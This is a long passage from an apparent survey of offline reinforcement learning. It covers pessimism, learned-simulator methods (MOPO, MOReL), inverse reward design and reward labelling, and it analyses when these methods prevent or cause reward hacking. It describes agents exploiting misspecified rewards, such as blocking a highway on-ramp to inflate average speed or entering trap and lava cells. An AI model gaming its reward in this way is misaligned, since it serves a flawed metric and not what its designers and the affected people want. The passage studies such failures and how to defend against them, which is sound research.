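Jin and colleagues also proved that for any algorithm, there is some environment and some log for which its expected loss is at least a fixed fraction of the uncertainty along the best policy's path. Pessimistic value iteration matches this lower bound up to the factor $\beta$. A better method might shrink that factor, but it can't remove the dependence on how well the log covers a good policy, because it can't recover information the log doesn't contain.

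$C^*$ is infinite when the log contains no record of something the best policy has to do. In his survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) concludes that consistent improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. He recommends estimating coverage before trying to improve on the recorded policy, and holding off deployment if coverage is poor.

### Training inside a learned simulator

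Counting visits gets nowhere with robots, since two recorded positions are hardly ever identical. A *dynamics model* offers another route. This is a network that learns from the log to predict which state follows each action, so it can serve as a simulator. The agent trains inside it and can practise situations that nobody recorded, but it will also find and exploit the simulator's mistakes. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, short for model-based offline policy optimisation, deal with this by changing the reward inside the simulator to

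$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the simulator is about what follows action $a$ in state $s$.

Their proof that this is safe compares the return in the simulator with the return in reality. Imagine that the policy runs in the simulator for the first $j$ steps and in the real environment from then on. With $j=0$ the return is the real one, and as $j$ grows it approaches the simulated one. Moving the switch one step later changes a single thing, which is that the simulator and not reality supplies one more next state. If $J(\pi)$ is the real return of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ its simulated return, adding up all these changes gives

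$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulator}}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^{t+1} g(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad g(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim \hat P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\big[V^\pi(s')\big]$$

where $\hat P$ and $P$ are the simulated and the real probabilities of the next state. The function $g$ says how much better the next state looks in the simulator than it would be in reality.

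We can't compute $g$ because it depends on the real values, but we can bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no state is worth more than 100 points. So if a simulator puts 1 per cent of the probability on the wrong next states, its estimate of the expected next value is off by at most 1 point. If $u(s,a)$ is at least the share of probability that the simulator misplaces, and $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma) = 99$, then the penalties along a simulated path add up to at least the simulator's overestimate, so the penalised return can't exceed the real return.

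The rest of the proof is the same as for the bandit, with policies in place of arms. The learned policy's real return is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of any other policy $\pi$. That in turn is at least $J(\pi)$ minus twice the penalties that $\pi$ collects in the simulator. Suppose the behaviour policy earns 50 and collects penalties of 2, a better policy earns 70 and collects 8, and a riskier one earns 90 and collects 30. These give lower bounds of 46, 54 and 30, so the learned policy's real return is at least 54. Yu and colleagues point out that the behaviour policy should collect very small penalties, because the simulator learned from its data, and that the learned policy should therefore at least roughly match the behaviour policy.

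With the worst-case value $\lambda = 99$, a simulator that misplaces 1 per cent of the probability at every step would lower the agent's reward by 0.99 a step, which is almost all of it. In practice Yu and colleagues tune $\lambda$. They train several networks, each of which predicts a mean and a spread for the next state, and use the largest predicted spread as $u$. They also keep simulated runs short and start them from recorded states, so that errors have little time to build up.

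The MOPO paper tested whether the agent could go beyond its data by relabelling records of a simulated robot that had learned to run with a reward for jumping while running. The best recorded trajectory scored 1,809 under the new reward, and MOPO reached 4,017. The best of the methods that stay close to the behaviour policy scored 1,070. Without the penalty, the same procedure averaged −981, and its scores varied enormously between runs.

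The gains stopped when the new task was too different from the old one. A four-legged robot trained on records of running straight ahead learned to run at an angle of 30 degrees and scored higher than its best recorded trajectory. At 60 degrees it scored 841, against 1,954 for the best recorded trajectory, and at 90 degrees its score was negative.

MOPO also did badly on some narrow data sets. On a hopping-robot data set that mixed medium and expert behaviour, it scored 24 on the D4RL scale, while plain imitation scored 112. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance present in its data.

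### A halt state for the unknown

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020), published in the same month as MOPO, also trains an agent inside a learned simulator. In its theory, a state-action pair is *known* if the simulator's prediction there is guaranteed to be accurate to within a set tolerance. All other pairs are unknown, even those where the simulator happens to be accurate without a guarantee. An unknown pair sends the agent to an artificial state called HALT, which it can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every step.

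In practice, Kidambi and colleagues train four networks on the same log, starting from different random initializations, to predict the next state. If any two predictions differ by more than a threshold, the method treats the state-action pair as unknown.

In the main theorem, the reward in HALT is $-R_{\max}$, the worst possible in the environment. A policy's value in the modified simulator can't be much higher than its real value, because a real run that leaves the known region can't turn out worse than HALT. The agent's loss relative to the best policy depends mainly on when the best policy first reaches an unknown state-action pair. If this happens after $T$ steps, the loss is at most $2R_{\max}\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$, plus terms that shrink as the data grow. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first term is about $73R_{\max}$ if the best policy leaves the known region after 100 steps, but only $1.3R_{\max}$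 if it leaves after 500.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If the best policy spends a thousandth of its time on state-action pairs missing from the log, and $\gamma = 0.99$, there are environments in which any algorithm loses at least $0.54R_{\max}$. In the same case, MOReL with unlimited data loses at most $20R_{\max}$. The two bounds scale the same way apart from a logarithmic factor, but their constants differ widely.

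### A charge or a wall?

MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step, so an agent can take a short risk if the gain is large enough. Suppose a shortcut saves 20 points and passes through three uncertain states, each with a 2-point penalty. A MOPO agent takes the shortcut and returns to familiar states with a net gain of 14 points. MOReL instead applies a threshold to the disagreement between its networks. If the disagreement stays under the threshold, the shortcut carries no penalty, even if the simulator is wrong there. If it goes over, the agent ends up in HALT, where the penalty outweighs the 20 points saved.

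Yu and colleagues describe this flexibility as a potential benefit of their softer penalty. It is a drawback when the agent's reward may be far too high in unfamiliar states, because a large enough reward can exceed the penalty. An agent that receives 10 points a step in an unfamiliar state and loses 2 to the penalty still gains 8 points a step by staying there. Under MOReL's rule, the agent collects at most one such reward before it halts.

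The benchmark results from 2020 favour ending simulated runs at uncertain transitions over subtracting a graded penalty. Over twelve D4RL data sets, Kidambi and colleagues report an average score of 64 for MOReL, which ends runs, 55 for conservative Q-learning and 37 for MOPO, which subtracts a penalty. But MOReL and MOPO also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy, so the scores don't isolate the effect of ending runs. Researchers still use both designs. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated run when it reaches an uncertain transition and counts all later rewards as zero. This deters the agent only if it expects positive future rewards, because if they were negative, stopping would increase its total reward.

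### Does disagreement measure error?

The theorems require $u$ to be at least as large as the simulator's real error, but the algorithms use an estimate of that error. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator "lacks theoretical guarantees", and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) likewise describes the quantities used in practice as heuristics that stand in for the bound.

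Uncertainty penalties commonly use one of two heuristics, which the literature sometimes confuses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the penalty in MOPO-style methods as disagreement between networks, which grows where data are scarce. The original MOPO instead used the spread each network predicts around its own estimate. This spread also includes real randomness in the environment, so the penalty can be large in a noisy situation even if the log covers it thoroughly.

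Yu and colleagues compared both heuristics with a penalty based on the simulator's true error. They could compute that error for two tasks because the "real" environment was itself a program.

| Penalty | Running robot, mixed data | Running robot, new reward for jumping |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 6,984 | 3,819 |
| Predicted spread | 6,406 | 4,017 |
| Disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 |
| None | 6,409 | −981 |

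On the jumping task, both heuristics performed nearly as well as a penalty based on the true error, or better. On the ordinary task, they did no better than no penalty, though their results varied less from run to run. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the comparison covers only final returns on two tasks and does not measure how closely either heuristic tracks the true error from state to state. A heuristic can yield a good policy on these tasks and still be badly wrong in states the policy never visits.

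Ensemble disagreement can miss errors that all the networks share, and adding more networks may not fix this. The networks learn from the same logged data and usually share a design, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If four networks all predict that a car will merge at 25 metres per second and it stays put, their disagreement is zero even though the error is large. Ensembles of reward models for language models have the same problem.

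### What the theorems take as given

In all of these theorems, the main uncertainty is about which state follows an action. Jin and colleagues estimate rewards from the log, so they also account for the sampling error in averaging noisy rewards, but they don't allow for a log whose rewards are wrong. Their one condition on the data, which they call compliance, is that each recorded reward and next state comes from the environment in which the agent will be judged. Jiang and Xie assume the same in their model of the data, where the recorded reward equals the true one.

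*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out in a footnote that MOPO's and MOReL's theorems assume the agent knows the reward function. Yu and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption by treating the reward as part of the next state, so that $u$ must also cover errors in predicting it. This would protect the agent from a poor prediction of the logged reward, but not from a log full of blocked on-ramps with high average speeds. Penalizing uncertain transitions would offer little protection there either, because cars that never move are easy to predict.

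Both teams mention reward design only in their closing remarks on wider impact. Yu and colleagues write that it can be difficult to specify a reward that produces the desired behaviour, and Kidambi and colleagues call for people to vet reward functions before an agent learns from them.

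## What changes when the reward itself is in doubt?

The guarantees of offline learning assume that recorded rewards are correct apart from noise. An offline learner's estimates and a designer's reward are both reliable in only part of the environment, but their errors have different sources and remedies.

| | Offline learning | Designed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Where the numbers are reliable | Support of the data set | Trusted region |
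| Source of error | Sampling error, from too few records | Misspecification, a gap between the reward and what the designer wants |
| What reduces the error | More data | More evidence of the designer's intent |

Sampling error makes the reward too high in some records and too low in others, so it averages out over many records. A misspecified reward has the same error in every record of a situation, so more records of that situation don't reduce it.

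### A formula has a value everywhere

Average speed is a formula that gives a definite number for any arrangement of cars, including one no driver has ever produced. The number doesn't show whether the designer had that arrangement in mind. A count-based penalty, like the one that steered the bandit agent away from an arm with a single trial, depends on how often a state appears in the log. An ensemble penalty depends on how much several networks' predictions differ. Neither penalty depends on whether the formula matches what the designer wanted.

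Suppose a log contains ten thousand visits to a blocked ramp, each with the average speed as its reward. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes a common assumption in offline theory, that after $n$ visits an estimated reward is off by at most $C/\sqrt{n}$. With $C = 3$, the penalty would be 3 metres per second after one visit and 0.03 after ten thousand. Blocking the ramp raised the average speed by 2.3 metres per second in the earlier example, so the penalty after ten thousand visits would remove about 1 per cent of the gain. An ensemble wouldn't help, because five networks trained on these records would all learn to predict the recorded speed.

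If the agent can compute the reward formula itself, as in a simulator, it has no reward uncertainty to penalise, even in states missing from the log. Only uncertainty about what happens next could keep it away from those states, and there is little of that when the cars are stationary.

A reward learned from labels is different, since a model trained on a few labelled records can at least be uncertain about the rest. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies tasks where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It shows that uncertainty about the learned reward depends only on the size and quality of the labelled data. Unlabelled records show how the environment behaves but not which outcomes are rewarded, so ten thousand unlabelled visits to a blocked ramp would leave the reward as uncertain as before.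 However, this result assumes that the labels come from the true reward. If the designer's formula produces the labels, the model will learn that formula, including its flaws.

### Four cases

Confinement to the data has a different effect depending on whether the log covers a situation and whether the designed reward is right there.

| | Reward is right | Reward is too high |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered by the log** | No harm, and the agent can improve on the data | Confinement misses the error |
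| **Not covered** | Confinement causes a loss | Confinement prevents the error |

Ordinary driving records contain no permanently blocked ramps, so a method that kept the agent's occupancy near the data would prevent it from blocking one. In a log from a city where road crews often closed the ramp, blocked ramps are well covered, so staying near the data doesn't guard against the reward error. The loss in the bottom left cell comes from good options that nobody has tried. For example, automated cars might merge in a tightly coordinated pattern that human drivers can't manage. As Steier notes, a pessimistic agent avoids poorly covered regions even if their true value is high. The reward can also be too low in some states, and then the agent passes up something good whether or not the log covers it.

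These effects can combine badly. Suppose ordinary merging gives an average speed of 25 metres per second, a blocked ramp gives 27.3, and a coordinated merge gives 28 and shortens everyone's commute. An agent that optimises the reward formula without restraint chooses the coordinated merge, as the designer would want. A confined agent whose log contains ramp closures but no coordinated merges blocks the ramp. Pessimism then causes reward hacking that the unrestrained agent avoids. This requires an unlucky log, and only experiments with deliberately wrong rewards can show whether pessimism usually reduces or increases reward hacking.

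### The written reward as evidence

One way to supply the missing uncertainty is to treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as a definition of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) takes this approach and treats the designer as fallible. Its central assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, judged by the true reward, in the environment they were designing for. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), keeps the same assumption.

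In their model, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of cells of each terrain that a robot crosses. The designer writes down weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$. The probability that some other weights $w$ are what the designer really wants is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

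Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average feature totals an agent collects when it optimises the written reward in the training environment. The product $w^\top\tilde\phi$ is the score of that behaviour if $w$ were the true reward. The constant $\beta$ measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so the fraction is large only if the written reward did well compared with the alternatives. $P(w)$ is the *prior*, the probability of $w$ before anyone has seen the written reward.

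Suppose a robot in the training map can reach its target by crossing either six cells of dirt or four cells of grass, and the written reward sends it along the dirt. One candidate for the true reward subtracts 1 point for every cell. Another subtracts 1 for each cell of dirt and 3 for each cell of grass. If the candidates start out equally likely, $\beta$ is 1, and half the rewards the designer could have written lead to each route, the candidate that penalises grass ends up with a probability of 89 per cent. A designer who didn't mind grass would have been more likely to write a reward that led to the shorter route.

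Suppose the training map contains no lava. No route crosses it, so the lava weight multiplies zero in $w^\top\tilde\phi$ and in every term of $\tilde Z(w)$. Lava weights of −8, −1 and 6 all fit the evidence equally well and keep their prior probabilities. Logging more visits to lava would not change this, because the evidence is the designer's choice of a reward for a map without lava. Visit counts and ensembles do not capture this uncertainty.

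### Planning for the worst candidate

The robot still has to act on this uncertainty. Maximising the average reward over the candidates would throw it away, since that is the same as planning with the average weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of candidate weights $w_i$ from the posterior (the updated probabilities) and choose the path $\xi$ with the best worst case:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi}\; \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top \phi(s_t)$$

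where $\phi(s_t)$ lists the features of the state at step $t$. Suppose the robot can reach its target over seven cells of dirt, at a cost of 7, or over two cells of dirt and one of lava. With the three lava weights above, the shortcut averages −3, so a robot that planned with averages would take it. Its worst case is −10, so the risk-averse robot keeps to the dirt.

The formula takes the minimum separately at each step. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried a single minimum over the whole path and found it substantially less robust. They suggest this is because the planner works with a limited sample of candidate reward functions. With one minimum per path, a single candidate has to assign low reward to every kind of terrain at once, whereas a minimum at each step can draw on different candidates for different terrains.

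Worst-case planning also needs a zero point, because adding a constant to every feature can change the worst-case plan, though it doesn't change the plan with the best average reward. If the features of one option are all set to zero, the robot will choose that option unless another is better under every candidate reward. Setting the starting state's features to zero tends to make the robot stay put when it is very uncertain. In the paper's comparison, the best zero point was the average feature totals from the training environment, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that in training. This is similar to keeping an agent near a reference policy. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) still lists the same choices of taking the worst case per state or per path and comparing with baseline features.

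### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. Apart from the target, the training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. Lava covers 5 per cent of the test maps. The researchers measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell.

In the simplest version, the robot has a separate feature for each terrain, including lava, but the designer set the lava weight without considering lava. A robot that took the written reward literally drove through the lava, and one that used inverse reward design went around it. Another version models reward hacking with two sensors that agree about every cell in training. In the test map, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The literal robot headed for the lava, while the risk-averse robot went to the target that both sensors identified,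 because nothing in the training maps indicated which sensor the designer meant to rely on.

The harder versions have no lava feature. The robot gets 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain, and the designer trains a reward predictor on 1,000 examples of grass, dirt and target, so the predicted reward for lava is arbitrary. Inverse reward design still kept the robot away from lava nearly as well as in the simple versions. All methods did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to sort cells into the three known terrains and then attached rewards to its output. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was quite likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Inverse reward design did worse because it uses a reward that is a weighted sum of the 50 numbers. The classifier's output is not such a sum, so behaviour that depended on it was harder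 to match. The paper plots the lava rates without giving exact numbers, so these comparisons show the pattern of results more than the size of the differences.

The results come from small maps with rewards that are weighted sums of features, and the method must solve planning problems during inference. It also needs the true reward, or something close to it, to be among the candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that risk-averse planning makes a robot avoid good surprises too, such as a giant pot of gold. In the example above, a gold cell would get the same three candidate weights as lava, so the planner would treat it the same way. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be essential.

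For the highway, the result depends on which behaviour in the training environment one uses. The formula assumes that the written reward works well there when an agent optimises it. But the designer chose average speed for an environment that included the on-ramp, and a strong optimiser blocks the ramp in that same environment. Applied literally, inverse reward design would treat the blocked ramp as evidence that the designer doesn't mind it. One could avoid this by computing $\tilde\phi$ from behaviour that the designer actually watched, such as that of Pan and colleagues' smaller networks, which merged. The formula allows this because it includes a model of the agent, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a near-optimal agent.

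### Low rewards for unlabelled data

Researchers in offline learning took up uncertain rewards because labels are expensive. Yu, Kumar and colleagues consider a robot that has a small set of records with rewards for the task at hand and a much larger set without any. Their method gives every unlabelled record the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero, and then runs an ordinary offline algorithm on both sets.

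If 100 of the 10,000 records of an action carry their true reward of 1, and the rest are unlabelled and given a reward of 0, the agent learns that the action is worth 0.01. Adding unlabelled records lowers the learned reward, whereas under a count-based penalty more records raise the penalised score. A designer who trusted average speed as a reward only in normal traffic could label only the records from normal traffic. Ten thousand visits to a blocked ramp would then all be given the lowest reward.

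Labelling the unlabelled records with zero reward introduces bias, but the extra records reduce sampling error. Yu and colleagues show that the bias grows in proportion to the length of the task and sampling error grows with its square, so the method helps most in long tasks with few labels and much unlabelled data. In a maze task with a four-legged robot and 10,000 labelled expert records, zero labels gave a score of 82.7 on the D4RL scale, compared with 17.2 for the labelled records alone and 83.1 for the full data with true rewards. Filling in the missing rewards with a model trained on the labelled records gave a score of zero. The zero labels worked even though, in one check, about 60 per cent of the unlabelled data showed the robot succeeding and so should not have been labelled zero.

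Zero labels have an advantage over learned rewards because they are never too high. A learned reward is too high in some places, and optimisation steers the agent towards them. But zero labels can do harm when the labelled data are mediocre and the unlabelled data are poor. With 10,000 medium-quality records of a hopping robot and a million random ones, the score fell from 28.7 to 9.9. Weighting the unlabelled records by how promising they looked raised it to 33.2.

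Hu and colleagues take a middle course. They train ten reward models on the labelled data and use a reward of

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\{\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ten predictions. With $k = 0$ this is plain reward prediction, and with a very large $k$ it assigns zero wherever the models disagree. Their error bound has one term that shrinks with all the data and another that shrinks only with the labelled data. Even with unlimited unlabelled records, the second term remains, and the agent would need four times as many labels to halve it.

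Neither zero labels nor plain prediction is reliably better in their experiments. With random labelled data and expert unlabelled data for the hopping robot, zero labels scored 4.3, plain prediction 84.7 and the penalised reward 92.3. With expert labelled and random unlabelled data, zero labels scored 53.3, plain prediction 27.9 and the penalised reward 42.7. On four tasks with doors and drawers, Yu and colleagues found that zero labels did better than prediction on average, while Hu and colleagues found that they did much worse. This may be partly because the two papers built on different offline algorithms, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning.

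A reward that falls to zero whenever labels are scarce can leave an agent with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case in which a pessimistic learner gives both candidate responses to a prompt a reward of zero, so it can't pick out the good one. The labels in the experiments with unlabelled data were all correct, so those experiments show only that pessimism copes with missing rewards. That is encouraging for a designer who withholds labels outside the trusted region, but the designer still has to know where to withhold them.

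### Discounting where people disagree

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, looks for signs of a bad reward in disagreement between human raters. The method trains several Q-networks and also collects several reward ratings for each state and action. It scores an action by

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1+\lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a)+\beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}$$

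where $\mu$ is the networks' average value, $\sigma_m$ is the spread of their values and $\sigma_h$ is the spread of the ratings. With the paper's settings, $\lambda = 2$ and $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, a rating spread of 1 halves an action's value even if the networks agree perfectly.

The main test is a 10-by-10 grid with a goal worth 10 points and three trap cells. The traps give 4 points in the reward that the agent observes, but count against it in the true reward. In the last 100 training episodes, a standard deep Q-network entered traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent 274 times, or 94 per cent fewer. Conservative Q-learning did slightly worse than the standard network, with 4,367 visits. One would expect this from the four cases, because the agents learn by trial and error and visit the traps constantly, so the traps are well covered but the reward there is wrong.

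Singha also tested the method with parts removed. An agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but didn't use them to discount entered traps 13.5 times, compared with 16.2 for the baseline. Discounting by the networks' disagreement alone cut this to 4, discounting by the raters' disagreement alone cut it to 9, and using both brought it to about zero. The networks' disagreement helped more than one would expect for a reward they could all learn, and this may be because it kept the agent away from the traps early in training, before the agent had learned their reward. Singha reports that the networks' disagreement fades with experience but the raters' disagreement doesn't.

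The raters, however, are simulated, and one of them gives ratings whose noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else. The experiment can't test the method's assumption that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest, because the simulation makes it true. If every rater liked the look of fast traffic, their ratings of a blocked ramp would agree even though they were wrong.

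Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Singha reports 10 trap visits on the 10-by-10 grid in one comparison and 274 in another. In a smaller grid, the agent's true return is −4.0 and its observed return is 9.1. By the paper's definition the gap is 13.1, but the paper gives 3.2. An agent that used all 40 steps without reaching the goal, losing 0.1 points per step, would also have a return of exactly −4.0. On a simulated walking robot, the method's return stayed near 110, the level the paper takes as stable walking, while other algorithms' returns reached about 350. On a hopping robot, the other algorithms' returns drifted only gradually from the reference level. The method is conservative, but the paper has no separate true reward for either robot, so it can't establish that the other algorithms were exploiting flaws in the reward.

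The formula also has a problem when values are negative. An action worth −4 scores −4 with no uncertainty, but if uncertainty doubles the denominator, the score rises to −2. The paper's proofs that uncertainty always lowers the score assume positive values. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty, as MOPO does, avoids this problem.

### Who marks out the trusted region?

All of these methods need someone to specify, directly or indirectly, where the reward can be trusted. A reference policy is the easiest way to do this, because a log of familiar behaviour often exists already. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound on the harm from a flawed reward uses distance from such a policy. But familiar behaviour isn't always approved behaviour. Drivers tailgate and road crews close ramps, and an agent that stays near their data inherits any errors in the reward for those situations.

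Inverse reward design relies on knowing the environments for which the designer wrote the reward. A development team may have a list of them, but the list is useful only if somebody watched what the agent did there. The method also describes environments in terms of features, so it can't represent uncertainty about a feature that nobody thought to include, such as how long each car has been waiting.

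Labelling states takes the most human effort, but people can at least choose which states to label. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026) studies which records in a fixed log a person should label. Its bound on the agent's loss has two parts. One depends only on the recorded transitions, so labelling cannot change it. The other is the reward uncertainty in the states that the best policy under the true reward would visit. Labels would ideally go to those states, but nobody knows that policy in advance. The paper's method, SURE, instead uses the current policy's value estimates to pick states where the reward is uncertain and from which the agent can reach states that currently look valuable. Zhang et al. report that, with few labels, SURE comes close to the performance achieved with a fully labelled log.

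Like the work on unlabelled data, this assumes that a label is the true reward. For the highway, labelling more data with the formula would only produce more average speeds, so a person would have to judge the traffic. That person also needs enough context. A car that has waited ten seconds on the ramp looks the same in a snapshot of positions and speeds as one that has waited an hour, so a rater who sees only the snapshot will give both the same label.

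## Can offline algorithms succeed with the wrong reward?

Ordinary offline algorithms sometimes do well with a wrong reward, even without the additions that methods using inverse reward design, zero labels or rater disagreement make to account for doubt about the reward.

D4RL's hopping robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. An agent that learned by trial and error from the negative of this reward would do best by falling over at once. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra, Kolobov and Cheng, 2023) reports that an offline agent trained on the negated reward, using the log of a mediocre policy, learned to hop forward for almost the whole test. It scored 91.5, compared with 44.3 for the policy in the log, 53.3 for imitation and 84.8 for the same algorithm with the true reward. The algorithm scored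 94.0 with a reward of zero everywhere and 92.3 with random rewards.

### When the log does the teaching

Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) had already found part of this pattern in *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*. They needed data sets on which the reward matters to test a method that learns a reward from people's comparisons of short recorded clips. To find them, they replaced every reward in a set of D4RL logs with zero, or with the log's average reward, and trained four offline algorithms. On expert-only logs, the agents often still performed like experts. On random or multi-task logs, such as one of an agent travelling to random goals in a maze, performance fell sharply. They kept the data sets on which performance fell by more than 25 per cent.

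Their explanation is that many offline algorithms resemble imitation. One of the four, advantage-weighted regression, copies the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out better than average. If every reward is zero, no action is better than average, so all the weights are equal and the algorithm becomes plain imitation. Implicit Q-learning also becomes imitation, because its weights $e^{\lambda(Q-V)}$ all equal 1 when $Q$ and $V$ are zero. In Li and colleagues' tests, it scored 53.1 on the hopper log with zero rewards, almost exactly the same as imitation.

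*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) also includes tasks that no trivial reward can solve. In one, the log shows a simulated robot moving between random points, and a person wants it to circle the area counter-clockwise. No record contains a full lap, but the agent learned to circle after a small number of comparisons by joining pieces of different records. With a reward of zero, it would have had no reason to prefer laps to any other route in the data.

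Resemblance to imitation can't explain the hopper result, because the agents with wrong rewards beat imitation by almost 40 points.

### Staying inside the data

Li and colleagues explain that gap with a theorem. Write $\tilde r$ for the recorded reward, which may be wrong, and let $c(s,a)$ be 1 if the data distribution gives the pair $(s,a)$ zero probability, and 0 otherwise. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

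$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\tilde r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le 0$$

The agent collects as much of the recorded reward as it can without leaving the support of the data. The algorithm has no explicit constraint that requires this, but pessimism produces the same effect by assigning low values to whatever the log doesn't contain. Li and colleagues use the metaphor of a *survival instinct* for this behaviour.

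The constraint applies to the agent's whole trajectory. An agent can take an action that appears in the data and still end up in states the data doesn't cover, for instance because the people collecting the data halted a run for safety. The constrained problem accounts for this later departure from the data, but BEAR's rule doesn't because it only compares actions within a state.

The proof rests on a property called *admissibility*. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that agrees with the recorded reward wherever there are data and takes any values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. One of these functions subtracts a large penalty for each step outside the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the recorded rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the penalty is 41. A run that stays inside the data earns at least −20, and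 a run that steps outside once earns at most 20 − 41 = −21. A policy that often left the data would do badly under this function, so an admissible algorithm can't return it.

Li and colleagues show that a range of algorithms are admissible in tasks small enough to represent in a table. The list includes variants of MOReL that also learn the reward, and similar variants of MOPO if the penalty outside the data is large enough. It doesn't include conservative Q-learning or implicit Q-learning. The theory also doesn't account for how hard it may be in practice to find a policy that stays inside the data.

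### Positive data bias

Staying within the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call a data distribution *positively biased* to degree $1/\epsilon$ for a set of possible rewards if, for each reward in the set, every policy that nearly maximises that reward while staying within the data has a true return within about $\epsilon$ of the best policy's. Suppose three policies stay within the data, with true returns of 90, 88 and 85. Whichever one a wrong reward favours, the agent loses at most 5 points, so the degree is 1/5. Adding data from a policy that earns 10 raises the worst loss to 80 and lowers the degree to 1/80.

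A log that comes entirely from the best policy has an infinite degree of positive bias, because an agent can stay inside the data only by copying that policy. Even rare mistakes in the log can break this property. If an expert makes a terrible choice once in a hundred times, an imitator makes it about as rarely, but a wrong reward can lead a pessimistic agent to make it every time because the choice is in the data's support.

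Another source of positive bias is a reward that is accurate inside the data. Suppose the recorded reward differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon_1$ on the pairs in the support and by any bounded amount elsewhere. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is then at most

$$\frac{2\,\epsilon_1}{1-\gamma}$$

plus terms that shrink as the data and the degree of pessimism grow. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_1 = 0.01$, that is 2 points in a task where a perfect policy could earn up to 100. The size of the error outside the data matters only in proportion to how often the agent goes there, which pessimism makes rare. This is the best formal support for using pessimism to confine an agent to a trusted region, and it requires the whole support of the data to lie inside that region. One bad region in the log is enough to break it, however few records it has.

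Two corollaries follow if the log covers the best policy. First, offline learning is *doubly robust*, meaning that it finds a near-optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. Second, if the log contains only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability, whatever the reward. The original data can include unsafe states, as long as they are deleted before training.

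### The key and the lava

The paper's smallest example is a 5-by-5 grid in which an agent has 20 moves to reach a key. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for every other move. The agent can walk through lava, and it stays at the key after reaching it. The dataset contains 100 copies of the best route and 400 copies of a route that the researchers cut off when the agent touched lava.

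Imitation copies the most common action in each state. Four out of five runs in the data head for the lava, so the imitator does too, and its return is −1.19. Pessimistic value iteration, the count-based algorithm of Jin and colleagues, reached the key with the best possible return, 0.92, whether it was given the true reward or zero, random or negated rewards.

The negated reward is the hardest case, because the agent now gets a reward of 1 for entering the lava and −1 for reaching the key. But the data contain no record of what happens after the lava, so the algorithm gives the state that follows a value lower than the return of any full run. If the penalty constant is 1 and ten moves remain, the paper's formula sets this value at −12, which brings the lava route to about −11. The key route has a reward of −0.92 and count penalties of at most 2, for a total of about −3 at worst, so the agent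 goes to the key.

The agent avoids the lava because of the rule for ending runs. If the researchers had let the lava runs continue for all 20 moves, the lava route would have scored about 0.2 under the negated reward, and the agent would have walked into the lava. By stopping those runs, they in effect used run length, instead of the reward, to record their judgement that lava is bad.

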